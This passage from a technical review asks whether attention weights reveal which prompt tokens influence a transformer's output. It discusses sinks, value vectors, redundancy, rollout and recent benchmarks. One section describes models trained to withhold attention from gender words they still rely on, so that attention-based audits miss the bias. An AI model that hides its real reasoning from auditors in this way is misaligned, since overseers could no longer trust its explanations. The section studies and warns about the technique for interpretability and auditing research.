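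Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One could instead require it to predict the model's behavior or the effect of an intervention. That seems the better standard for prompt tokens, since we can check it by ablating a token, whether or not another token would pass the same test.

Researchers still rely on the reply. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats it to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, then removes the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. The evidence comes from this removal test, which would be just as informative if the reply were wrong.

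### Models trained to hide what they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries only had to attend differently from the original. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to withhold attention from particular words that they still used. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in \text{forbidden}} a_i\Bigr)$$

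The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 1. Because an auditor might look at each of BERT's many heads separately, one version applies the penalty to whichever head attends most to the forbidden words.

In one task, the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged the model to rely on words such as "Ms." and "he". In a second task, the model identifies the person's gender, using labels that came from the pronouns. In a third, they attached a random sentence from Wikipedia to a film review and forbade every word of the review. The table gives the attention to the forbidden words and the accuracy, both in percent, before and after training with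 the penalty.

| Model and task | Attention before | Attention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 50.3 | 0.08 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| BiLSTM, gender | 96.8 | < 0.000001 | 100 | 100 | 63.3 |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 77.7 | 0.04 | 76.9 | 60.6 | 49.1 |
| BERT (top head), occupation | 99.7 | < 0.001 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 95.0 |
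| BERT (top head), film reviews | 96.2 | < 0.01 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 50.4 |

The gender task is the clearest case. A model without the pronouns gets 63% right, so a model that gets everything right must be using them, even though it gives them practically no attention. The occupation task is less clear because the gender words add only two or three points of accuracy. The BiLSTM did lose accuracy on film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it was too small to learn both the task and the attention pattern, since BERT managed to learn both.

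To find out how the information still reached the output, they set the BiLSTM's attention to the pronouns to exactly zero after training. It still identified more than 99% of genders correctly, so its encoder must have copied the pronouns' content into neighbouring vectors. A model without an encoder can't do that, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had learned much longer vectors for the gender words, so a tiny attention weight was enough to pass on their information.

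The trick also works on tasks where attention is clearly useful. When a model has to reverse a sequence, we know exactly which input token determines each output token. That input token received 94.1% of the attention in ordinary models and 0.01% in the manipulated ones, which still got 99.8% of the tokens right. Models without attention got 84.1% right. Some manipulated models shifted their attention one or two positions away from the right token. In English-to-German translation, cutting attention to the matching words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the quality score only from 24.4 to 23.7, but cutting it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6.

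Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students biographies with highlighted words and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although the model still depended on gender. They also rated how well the highlights captured the model's reasons, giving the manipulated attention 2.67 out of 4 and the original 3.00. Highlights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's got only 1.00, because that method tends to put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three students is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly with each other.

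An auditor who sees little attention to gender words therefore can't conclude that a model ignores gender, especially if the company under audit trained the model. The auditor would need to replace the gender words and see whether the predictions change. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar danger in court, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes its explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

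### How faithful, and for which inputs

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the two sides of the dispute also rest on different assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace assume that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Two different heatmaps for the same text and prediction violate this assumption. The argument from trained adversaries relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method must explain them alike.

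Jacovi and Goldberg state these assumptions without defending them, and the one about models is doubtful. Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated BiLSTM makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, but it first moves the pronouns' content to other positions. The two models compute their answers differently, so their attention should differ. But neither set of weights shows where the content at a position came from.

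Interpreting any heatmap of words also requires assuming that each word contributes independently of the others. That assumption fails when words are redundant, whether the scores come from attention or from deleting one word at a time.

Since these assumptions almost never hold completely, Jacovi and Goldberg want to grade faithfulness, either for each model and task or for each kind of input, rather than look for counterexamples. Separating kinds of input helps with the diabetes records, where one overall verdict on attention would hide a difference. For records with the diagnosis, Jain and Wallace (by searching) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (by training) both had difficulty finding different attention that left the output unchanged. For records without it, even a new random seed changed the attention.

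### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think the dispute is about the wrong tool. Most of the papers in it aim to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input saliency methods, such as gradients and ablation, are designed for that purpose. They follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe a single point in it. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, when they could have used the gradients.

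They accept that attention takes little compute to obtain, but point out that a gradient needs only one extra backward pass and a line of code in common software. Even for translation, where attention first became popular as a way to show which words correspond, they cite a 2019 study in which saliency methods matched words better.

Saliency also has problems. Besides the unusual inputs that deletion creates, they note that some saliency methods have proved unreliable, and that a score for each word is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They don't endorse a particular method, and they accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster.

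This argument against attention as an explanation is hard to answer. It also weakens one reason for shortlisting by attention. One backward pass adds little compute to the ablations that follow, so saving compute is a poor reason on its own to prefer attention for explaining a single output. Attention saves more time in a system that has to score every output as it is generated, as the timings by Lan and colleagues showed. Otherwise, the choice depends on which ranking puts more of the influential tokens near the top.

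### A human study of heatmaps

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether such explanations help people. They randomly assigned 180 psychology students to nine groups and showed them how an image classifier labelled photographs of birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group, and the ninth saw none. The students then predicted which images the classifier would label correctly.

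Akula and Zhu class five methods as attention-based, all of which highlight regions of the image. Students who saw these highlights predicted the classifier's performance no better than students who saw no explanations, and rated their usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Three other methods got ratings of 6.1 to 7.4, and two of them also improved the predictions significantly. One of these two names concepts that mattered, such as stripes, and the other shows what change to the image would have changed the label.

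The title claims more than the study shows. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layers, and none of the five methods uses attention weights. They include layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bastings and Filippova list among the alternatives to attention, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Any evidence the study provides against attention would therefore also apply to saliency maps. The study also measures how useful explanations are to people, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that usefulness is no evidence of faithfulness. The results do suggest that even an accurately highlighted image may not help people much until someone tells them what would happen if the highlighted part were different.

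### What the dispute leaves for shortlisting

The fact that other attention weights would have led to the same output is no reason to expect the shortlisted tokens to fail their tests, because a shortlist doesn't have to be the only valid one. If a second model with different attention gives the same answers, its shortlist may differ, and each list can still be good for its own model. However, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that one model's attention can be used in place of another's.

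The weak correlations between attention weights and the effects of deleting words are a more serious problem for a shortlist, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept them. Their results with the simple model show that learned weights favour informative words on average. This is compatible with a weak correlation, but we can't tell from it how many influential words a list of 20 would miss.

Pruthi and colleagues' result shows how a shortlist based on attention can miss tokens that matter. Gender words made up 6.5% of the biographies. The ordinary BiLSTM gave them 50.3% of its attention, nearly eight times their share of the text, so a shortlist would have included them. After training with the penalty, they got about an eightieth of their share and would have been among the last tokens anyone tested. Accuracy did not drop, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Few developers would train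 a model this way by accident. But if a developer has a reason to hide a model's use of certain words, or if the question is whether the model uses them, those words should go on the shortlist regardless of their attention.

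## Why can a token receive much attention and change little, or the reverse?

Pruthi and colleagues had to train their models to give little attention to words that mattered. In ordinary models, a token can receive much attention and have little influence, or the reverse, without any such training, for at least seven reasons. Some of these add false candidates to the shortlist, and others keep influential tokens off it.

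### The length and direction of value vectors

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. A token with weight 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.4, five times as long, but ranking by weight puts this token far below the first.

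Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed ranking by the length of the weighted vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

Here $b_V$ is a learned constant, and $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the head's output to the full width of the residual stream. They compared this measure with plain weights in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the length of $f(x_j)$ varied by about 22% around its mean, so the weight is a reasonable approximation of the product for most tokens, but not for those that get the most attention. For the separator that BERT places after each passage, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so large weights mostly went with short vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

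Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. The shorter vectors reduce the influence of words like "the" in BERT, and attention weights don't measure this reduction.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on German-to-English translation, checking whether the top-ranked German word was the one human annotators had matched to the English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% when ranking by lengths and 29.8% when ranking by weights. The gain is modest, and agreement with human annotations doesn't show that the measure predicts the effect of deleting a token.

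Length ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the measure. With $\tilde v_j$ for the value vector after the output matrix and $o_i$ for the output at position *i*, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij}\tilde v_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

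It is the share of the output that a token supplies in the output's own direction. The shares sum to 1, and a token that works against the output gets a negative one. In the earlier example of "The cat sat" (leaving out the output matrix), the three measures disagree about which token comes first:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of weighted vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.482 |
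| cat | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.283 |
| sat | 0.245 | 0.346 | 0.235 |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used each measure to score every token's value vector in every head, set the highest-scoring vectors to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. They also tried zeroing the lowest-scoring vectors, which should do little harm. Contribution weights did best almost throughout and raw attention did worst, with the length-based measures in between. Direction mattered more than length. For tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying the weight by length raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%.

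These tests are not enough to justify a shortlist of prompt tokens. They zeroed vectors inside particular heads instead of removing words from the prompt, and they measured each token's average contribution to all later positions instead of its contribution to one answer.

A token that matters can also have a contribution weight of zero. Suppose a head puts 0.4 on the vector (5, 0), 0.4 on (−5, 0) and 0.2 on (0, 1). The output is (0, 0.2), and the contribution weights are 0, 0 and 1. But zeroing the first vector would change the output to (−2, 0.2). Kobayashi and colleagues' measure gives the size of the change from zeroing each vector, which is 2 for each of the first two tokens and 0.2 for the third.

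Ignoring value vectors therefore adds tokens with large weights and short vectors to the shortlist, and it can keep out tokens with small weights and long vectors.

### Attention sinks

The most common false candidates are attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads in Llama and other widely used models. Other sinks include punctuation and special marker tokens.

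Translation models also have attention sinks. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured how Meta's NLLB-200 model distributes attention over English sentences while translating them into four African languages. The words themselves received between 9% and 17% of the attention. Most of the rest went to special tokens, mainly the one that marks the end of the sentence.

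The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1 even if no token is relevant. Four tokens that all have a score of 0 get a weight of 0.25 each, and so do four tokens that all have a score of −10. A head that has nothing useful to copy at some position therefore can't give every token a weight near zero, but it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

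*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a model to put attention on a token that contributes almost nothing to the output. In the task it analyses, the model must output the average of the tokens so far at the one position marked by a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost without error must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without the trigger. In a model with more layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. The head needs the content of the ordinary tokens to compute the average, so it can't give them value vectors of zero. The first token has no content in this task, so its value vector can be zero.

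Ran-Milo also showed that the sink is unnecessary if each score passes through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, instead of the softmax, because all the weights can then be zero at once. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that a gate on the head's output also removes the reason to keep a sink, because it lets the head emit nothing.

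The proof covers one artificial task, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

A token may become the sink for reasons unrelated to its content. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) changed parts of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured how much attention the first token received from the second half of a 40-token text.

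| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's content but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Remove the constants added to the queries | 0.251 |
| Skip the feed-forward networks | 0.283 |

GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to represent its position, and the sink depends on that vector. The third change in the table removes the term $b_Q \cdot k_j$ from the attention score. This term appears when a head adds a constant $b_Q$ to every query, and it raises the score of token *j* by the same amount from every position. It is very large for the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many models without such constants also have sinks, so those models must produce them differently.

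Sinks can still be useful. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in Llama 3.1 8B received 71% of the attention but supplied only 14% of the output. (Their table lists identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake. For the 1B model, the figures are 63% and 24%.) Yet as they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model got steadily worse at predicting text.

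They explain this by the direction of the vector. Value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, so many tiny weights can add up to a noticeable push that nobody needs. The sink's vector points slightly the other way and cancels some of it. In one dimension, suppose the ordinary tokens have an average value of 2 and the sink has −1. With a weight of *a* on the sink, the output is

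$$-a + 2(1-a) = 2 - 3a$$

The output is zero when the sink gets two thirds of the weight and −1 when it gets all of it, so a head can output zero with less than full attention on the sink. In the real model the cancellation is only partial, because the average cosine between the sink's vector and the others is about −0.2.

Other evidence suggests that models rely on sinks, though perhaps more than they need to. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the start-of-text token can badly degrade a model that learned to depend on it, even though many of the heads that attend to it look expendable. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without removing them, and its scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

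Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes, depend less on sinks than models that write from left to right. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that masking these models' strongest sinks causes only minor losses. But *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports consistent improvements from giving them a sink that stays in one place. For diffusion models that generate images, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that the attention a token receives doesn't reliably predict whether the model needs that token to make the image match the description.

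Whether to leave the first token out of a ranking therefore depends on what one wants to find out. Masking it may lower the log-probability of almost any output, so it does have influence in the sense defined earlier, but that effect doesn't explain why the model gave this answer and not another. The ablation method also matters. If the sink depends on position, as in GPT-2, masking the first position removes the sink, while deleting the first word makes the next word the sink.

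Sinks later in the prompt, such as the full stops that AgentWatcher uses as markers, need more care because, unlike a decoder's first token, they can store information about the prompt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes two readings of sinks, as the empty option or as a place where the model stores information to collect later.

### Relayed information

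A token can influence the output without the output position ever attending to it. Suppose position *k* reads token *j* in the first layer, and the last position *i* reads position *k* in the second. Write *W* for the value and output matrices of the second layer combined. Ignoring the feed-forward network, the last position receives

$$a^{(2)}_{ik}\left(x_k + a^{(1)}_{kj} v_j\right) W = a^{(2)}_{ik}\, x_k W + a^{(2)}_{ik}\, a^{(1)}_{kj}\, v_j W$$

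The second term is token *j*'s content. If the two weights are 0.6 and 0.5, that content reaches the last position multiplied by 0.3, even if the last position directly gives token *j* a weight of only 0.01. In the questions that Yoon and colleagues studied, most of the influence of "not" travelled this way, through words like "capital".

When one token relays content from another, ranking tokens by the attention they receive from the output position places the relay above the source. The relay may be a false candidate, because deleting it from the prompt may change little if other positions also received the content.

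Although the vectors in BERT mix information from many tokens, Brunner and colleagues found that the largest contributions from other tokens came on average from immediate neighbours. The share from distant tokens grew in later layers. They could also still identify the original token from 93% of the vectors in the last layer. The vector at a high-ranked position can therefore usually still be matched to its own token, and if its influence comes from elsewhere, the neighbouring words are the first place to look. BERT uses context from both directions and their texts had at most 92 tokens, so the pattern may be weaker in a long prompt for a modern model.

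### Redundancy

Redundancy like that of the two mentions of France needs no special rule in the model. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a score of −2, plus 5 for "a waste of time" and 5 for "I walked out", and converts the total into the probability that the review is negative using the standard logistic function:

| Phrases present | Score | Probability of "negative" | Drop in log-probability |
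|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 | – |
| Either one | 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 |

The model simply adds up the evidence, and the probability has little room left to rise once one phrase is there.

In this case, the attention weights may be correct and the test misleading. A model that attends to both phrases is using both, but each looks like a false candidate when we test it separately, so we need to test them together.

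Redundancy can also push true candidates down the ranking, because the softmax divides attention among the copies. If one mention of a name has the same exponentiated score as all the other tokens combined, it gets a weight of 0.5. With five such mentions, each gets one sixth. The problem is worse when the copies have unequal scores. If two mentions have scores of 6 and 4 and the other tokens are negligible, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Deleting the first mention raises the second's weight to nearly 1, so a mention that received little attention can fully replace the deleted one.

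Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, say that a property of the input faithfully explains a prediction only if the prediction would have been different without it. This makes redundancy awkward, because neither phrase alone explains the verdict on the review, though the two together do. Naim and Asher accept that such redundancy may be harmless in text classification.

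### Influence through queries and keys

Attention weights show which tokens a head copied from, but a token can also matter because it changes where a head attends. Take the prompt "Anna has a red ball. Ben has a blue ball. What colour is Ben's ball?" A head at the last position may put most of its weight on "blue" and copy it. It attends to "blue" rather than "red" because of the word "Ben" in the question, but it doesn't need to attend to that word itself.

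Split the vector at the last position into *r*, the part that came from "Ben", and *u*, everything else. The score for any token *j* then has two parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(u W_Q) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \frac{(r W_Q) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

If the first part is the same for "red" and "blue", that part alone would give them equal weight. If the second part is larger by 3 for "blue", the weight on "blue" becomes about 20 times ($e^3$) the weight on "red".

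Some earlier head must have brought the information about "Ben" to the last position, so the word gets some attention somewhere. But the size of that attention weight doesn't reliably indicate the size of the effect, because the softmax is exponential. Doubling *r* turns a ratio of 20 into 400.

Ran-Milo's task is an extreme case. If the trigger is the 101st token, the correct output at that position is the average of 100 tokens, including the trigger itself. A head that computes this average by spreading its weight evenly gives the trigger 1%, the same as each of the others. But if the trigger were replaced with an ordinary token, the output should be zero. A head that Ran-Milo describes in Llama 2 7B behaves similarly. It is active on computer code but attends mostly to the first token in ordinary prose. Any token that helps the model recognise a text as code may therefore influence everything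 this head does.

This cause mainly hides true candidates, which tend to be question words, instructions and other tokens that determine which information is relevant. It can also create false candidates, because a token whose key attracts attention from everywhere, like the first token in GPT-2, gets a high weight whatever the question is.

### Different weights, same output

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that gave the same predictions with different attention weights. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text is long enough, a single head can produce exactly the same output from different weights.

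Stack the value vectors of the *n* tokens, after the output matrix, as the rows of a matrix *T*. The head's output at one position is $aT$, where *a* is the row of attention weights. Now add a vector $\tilde a$ to the weights. The output stays the same, and the new weights are still valid, if

$$\tilde a\, T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde a_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

The first condition puts $\tilde a$ in the left null space of *T*. The rank of *T* is at most $d_v$, the number of entries in a value vector, so the first two conditions together impose at most $d_v + 1$ independent constraints on *n* unknowns. This leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ free directions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions also meets the third condition. A prompt of 2,000 tokens with 128 entries per value vector has at least 1,871 such directions.

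The smallest example needs three tokens and one-entry value vectors. Let the values be 1, 2 and 3 and the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an output of 2. The vector (1, −2, 1) meets the first two conditions, since 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Adding 0.3 times this vector changes the weights to 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The middle token goes from the highest weight to zero, but the output is still 2.

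Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space, because it has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, raw and effective attention were identical for texts with fewer than 64 tokens and became less similar as texts got longer. Effective attention also lacked the raw weights' peak on the separator in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using vector lengths.

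In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that the proof's alternative weights must also be ones that queries and keys can produce. The table of scores before the softmax has a rank of at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, which rules out many alternatives. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, but still not unique.

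Naim and Asher project the weights differently so that they still sum to 1. The result can be negative, although they say they have proved otherwise. In the three-token example, their projection turns weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The projection still identifies which weights have the same effect, but one can't read the results as shares.

The same algebra shows how a heavily weighted token can have no influence. From the formula for masking a token and renormalising the rest, the change in the head's output is

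$$o_i' - o_i = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ij}}\,(o_i - v_j)$$

In the three-token example, the middle token has 60% of the weight, but masking it changes nothing because its value, 2, is the same as the output. In general, a token whose value vector is close to the weighted average is a false candidate for that head, however large its weight. The token is redundant within the head because the other tokens together supply the same content.

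### Feed-forward networks

Attention weights contain no information about the feed-forward network in each layer, which can amplify what a head has delivered or discard it.

Suppose one unit in the network outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if the input is 1 or less. Token A supplies 0.9 of the input and token B supplies 0.2, so the unit outputs 0.1. Removing either token reduces the output to zero, so B is as influential as A despite supplying less than a quarter as much. Without B, the unit would already output zero, and removing A would make no difference. Feed-forward networks can therefore cause attention weights to miss tokens that affect the output and select tokens that don't.

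They also affect the attention weights of later layers. Skipping all of them in GPT-2 halved the attention to the first token. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues traced the attention sink to a single layer, the seventh, where the feed-forward network and the scaling step before it make the first token's vector hundreds of times larger. The sink appears in the next layer.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their length-based measure to the residual connection and the scaling step. The extended measure covers the whole attention block but not the feed-forward network that follows it.

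### What rollout corrects

Rollout partly corrects for only one of these causes, relayed information. It gives the original token some credit for what arrives through another position, but it assumes that a head copies everything at a position in proportion. If the vector at a comma is 70% comma and 30% "not", rollout splits the credit 70/30, even if the head's value matrix keeps only the "not" part.

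Attention rollout doesn't address the other causes because its only inputs are attention weights and a fixed share for the residual connection. Two tokens with the same weights get the same score whatever their value vectors are, and a token that influences where a head attends gets credit only for the content it passed on. Rollout still splits credit between redundant phrases, and it gives different scores to different weights even when they produce the same output. It also ignores the feed-forward networks.

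Sinks also speed up rollout's drift towards the first token. Suppose every position after the first gives the first token 71% of its attention in each of 32 layers, as the average for Llama 3.1 8B would suggest. With the usual residual share of 0.5, each layer leaves the other tokens with 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.29, or about 65%, of their previous score. After 32 layers, their combined score is about one millionth of the total.

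## Do attention scores find the influential tokens in today's language models?

Much of the evidence so far comes from small classifiers or from measurements inside single heads. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested attention on models that generate text. Any such test needs a way to tell which tokens matter. Some teams plant an answer in the prompt, so they know where the relevant words are. Others delete tokens or intervene inside the model and measure how the output changes. The two approaches can disagree, because a planted answer shows where the information is but not how much the output would change without a particular word.

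### A password hidden in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated text and asked the model for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored how important each prompt token was to the output "Yin". The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the relevant parts of the prompt: the general instructions at the start, the hidden sentence and the question.

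Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of score. AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, weights attention heads by what it has learned from ablations. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time, and TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by removing random groups of tokens. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number to the attention scores of each prompt token. It searches for the numbers that make the answer most likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. ABO did best at every length, but its search takes 50 to 200 steps per example, which requires far more computation than reading off attention weights.

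The table gives the hit ratios for Mistral 7B, in percent, by length of the prompt in tokens.

| Method | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient length | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
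| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method put more than 94% of its score on irrelevant text. The results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were similar. Zhang and colleagues tested attention rollout only on Llama 2 7B, with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and its hit ratio also dropped as the text got longer. In a map of the AT2 scores, the score given to unrelated text went mostly to function words and punctuation.

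A map with 94% of its highlighting in the wrong place is useless as an explanation. The result is less of a problem for a shortlist, which depends on the order of the tokens and not on their share of the total score. At 10,000 tokens, the relevant parts make up 0.72% of the prompt, or 72 tokens. AT2 gave them 5.6% of the score, so the average relevant token scored about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one. At 1,000 tokens, the ratio was only about three. By this measure, AT2 got better at separating the two groups as the text grew, and the hit ratio fell because there were many more irrelevant tokens, each with a small score.

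TokenSHAP scored only 3.7% even though it estimates importance by removing tokens, which supports this reading. With any method, small errors on 9,928 irrelevant tokens add up to a large total.

A handful of the 72 tokens with very high scores can raise the average, though, so the hidden password could still rank below hundreds of irrelevant words. The hit ratio also counts the instructions at the start as relevant, so a method that put its whole score on the first token, the usual attention sink, would get 100%. The rank of "Yin" in the hidden sentence would be a better measure for a shortlist, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

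They did run an ablation test. They took questions about Wikipedia articles, removed the lowest-scoring tokens from the prompt and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy in percent.

| Method | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient length | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| AtMan | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 |
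| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| ABO | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

With 10% of the tokens removed, accuracy was 82% for AT2. The top tenth of its ranking therefore contained enough of the prompt to produce about two thirds of those correct answers. That is decent recall for a filter, and much better than the gradient's when only 5% of the prompt is left. This result goes against Bastings and Filippova's advice to use gradients instead of attention, at least for attention with learned head weights. The test didn't include rollout or the plain average.

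### Rankings compared with interventions

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, compared rollout with interventions inside the model. Their own method, HETA, computes a score for each prompt token *i* from three parts:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a version of rollout that also accounts for the lengths of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the token's input vector changes. This can reveal influence where the gradient is close to zero. $I_i$ is the change in the model's prediction when the token is masked. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 0.5.

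To test a ranking, they replaced the top-ranked tokens' contributions to the output position with the corresponding values from a reference run, a technique called activation patching. They then measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. The test used 2,000 examples of up to 512 tokens. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured drops, then the percentage of each method's top ten tokens whose patching lowered the log-probability by less than 0.01.

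| Ranking | Correlation, GPT-J 6B | Correlation, Llama 3.1 70B | Top ten with little effect, GPT-J 6B | Top ten with little effect, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 12% | 14% |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.59 | 21% | 23% |
| HETA without $M_i$ | 0.53 | 0.51 | 27% | 28% |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 | 30% | 31% |
| Gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 | 35% | 36% |

Rollout scores agreed with the interventions clearly less than HETA scores did, and less than they had on Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, where the correlation was 0.71. But the comparison between HETA and attention is unfair, because HETA masks every token in turn to compute $I_i$, so it already includes the kind of measurement used to judge it. HETA also needs at least one forward pass per token, and a shortlist is supposed to avoid those passes.

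The other results in the table are fairly favorable to attention. About seven of rollout's top ten tokens had an effect above the threshold. That would be good precision for a shortlist, but the threshold is low (a drop of 0.01 makes the output 1% less likely) and there is no figure for random tokens. Rollout also did better than gradients on both models. Without the attention-based part, HETA's correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on GPT-J, so attention must carry information about influence that the other two parts lack.

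In a more ordinary deletion test on GPT-J, the methods' scores were closer. Pramanik and colleagues report 0.60 for HETA, 0.53 for rollout and 0.52 for integrated gradients. A higher score means that deleting the top-ranked tokens did more damage.

They also tested the methods on prompts with a planted answer. Each prompt starts with a passage from a story, continues with a passage that answers a science question, and ends with the question. The measure is the share of the score on the evidence in the science passage minus the share on the story. Rollout scored between −0.39 and −0.52 on the four models. However, the irrelevant story always comes first, so rollout's drift towards early tokens could produce this result regardless of what the passages contain. The table also gives HETA scores of 4.25 to 5.10, which are impossible under this definition because the shares add up to 1. Either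 the definition or the figures must be mistaken, which is a reason for caution about the paper's other numbers too.

### Moving attention and watching the output

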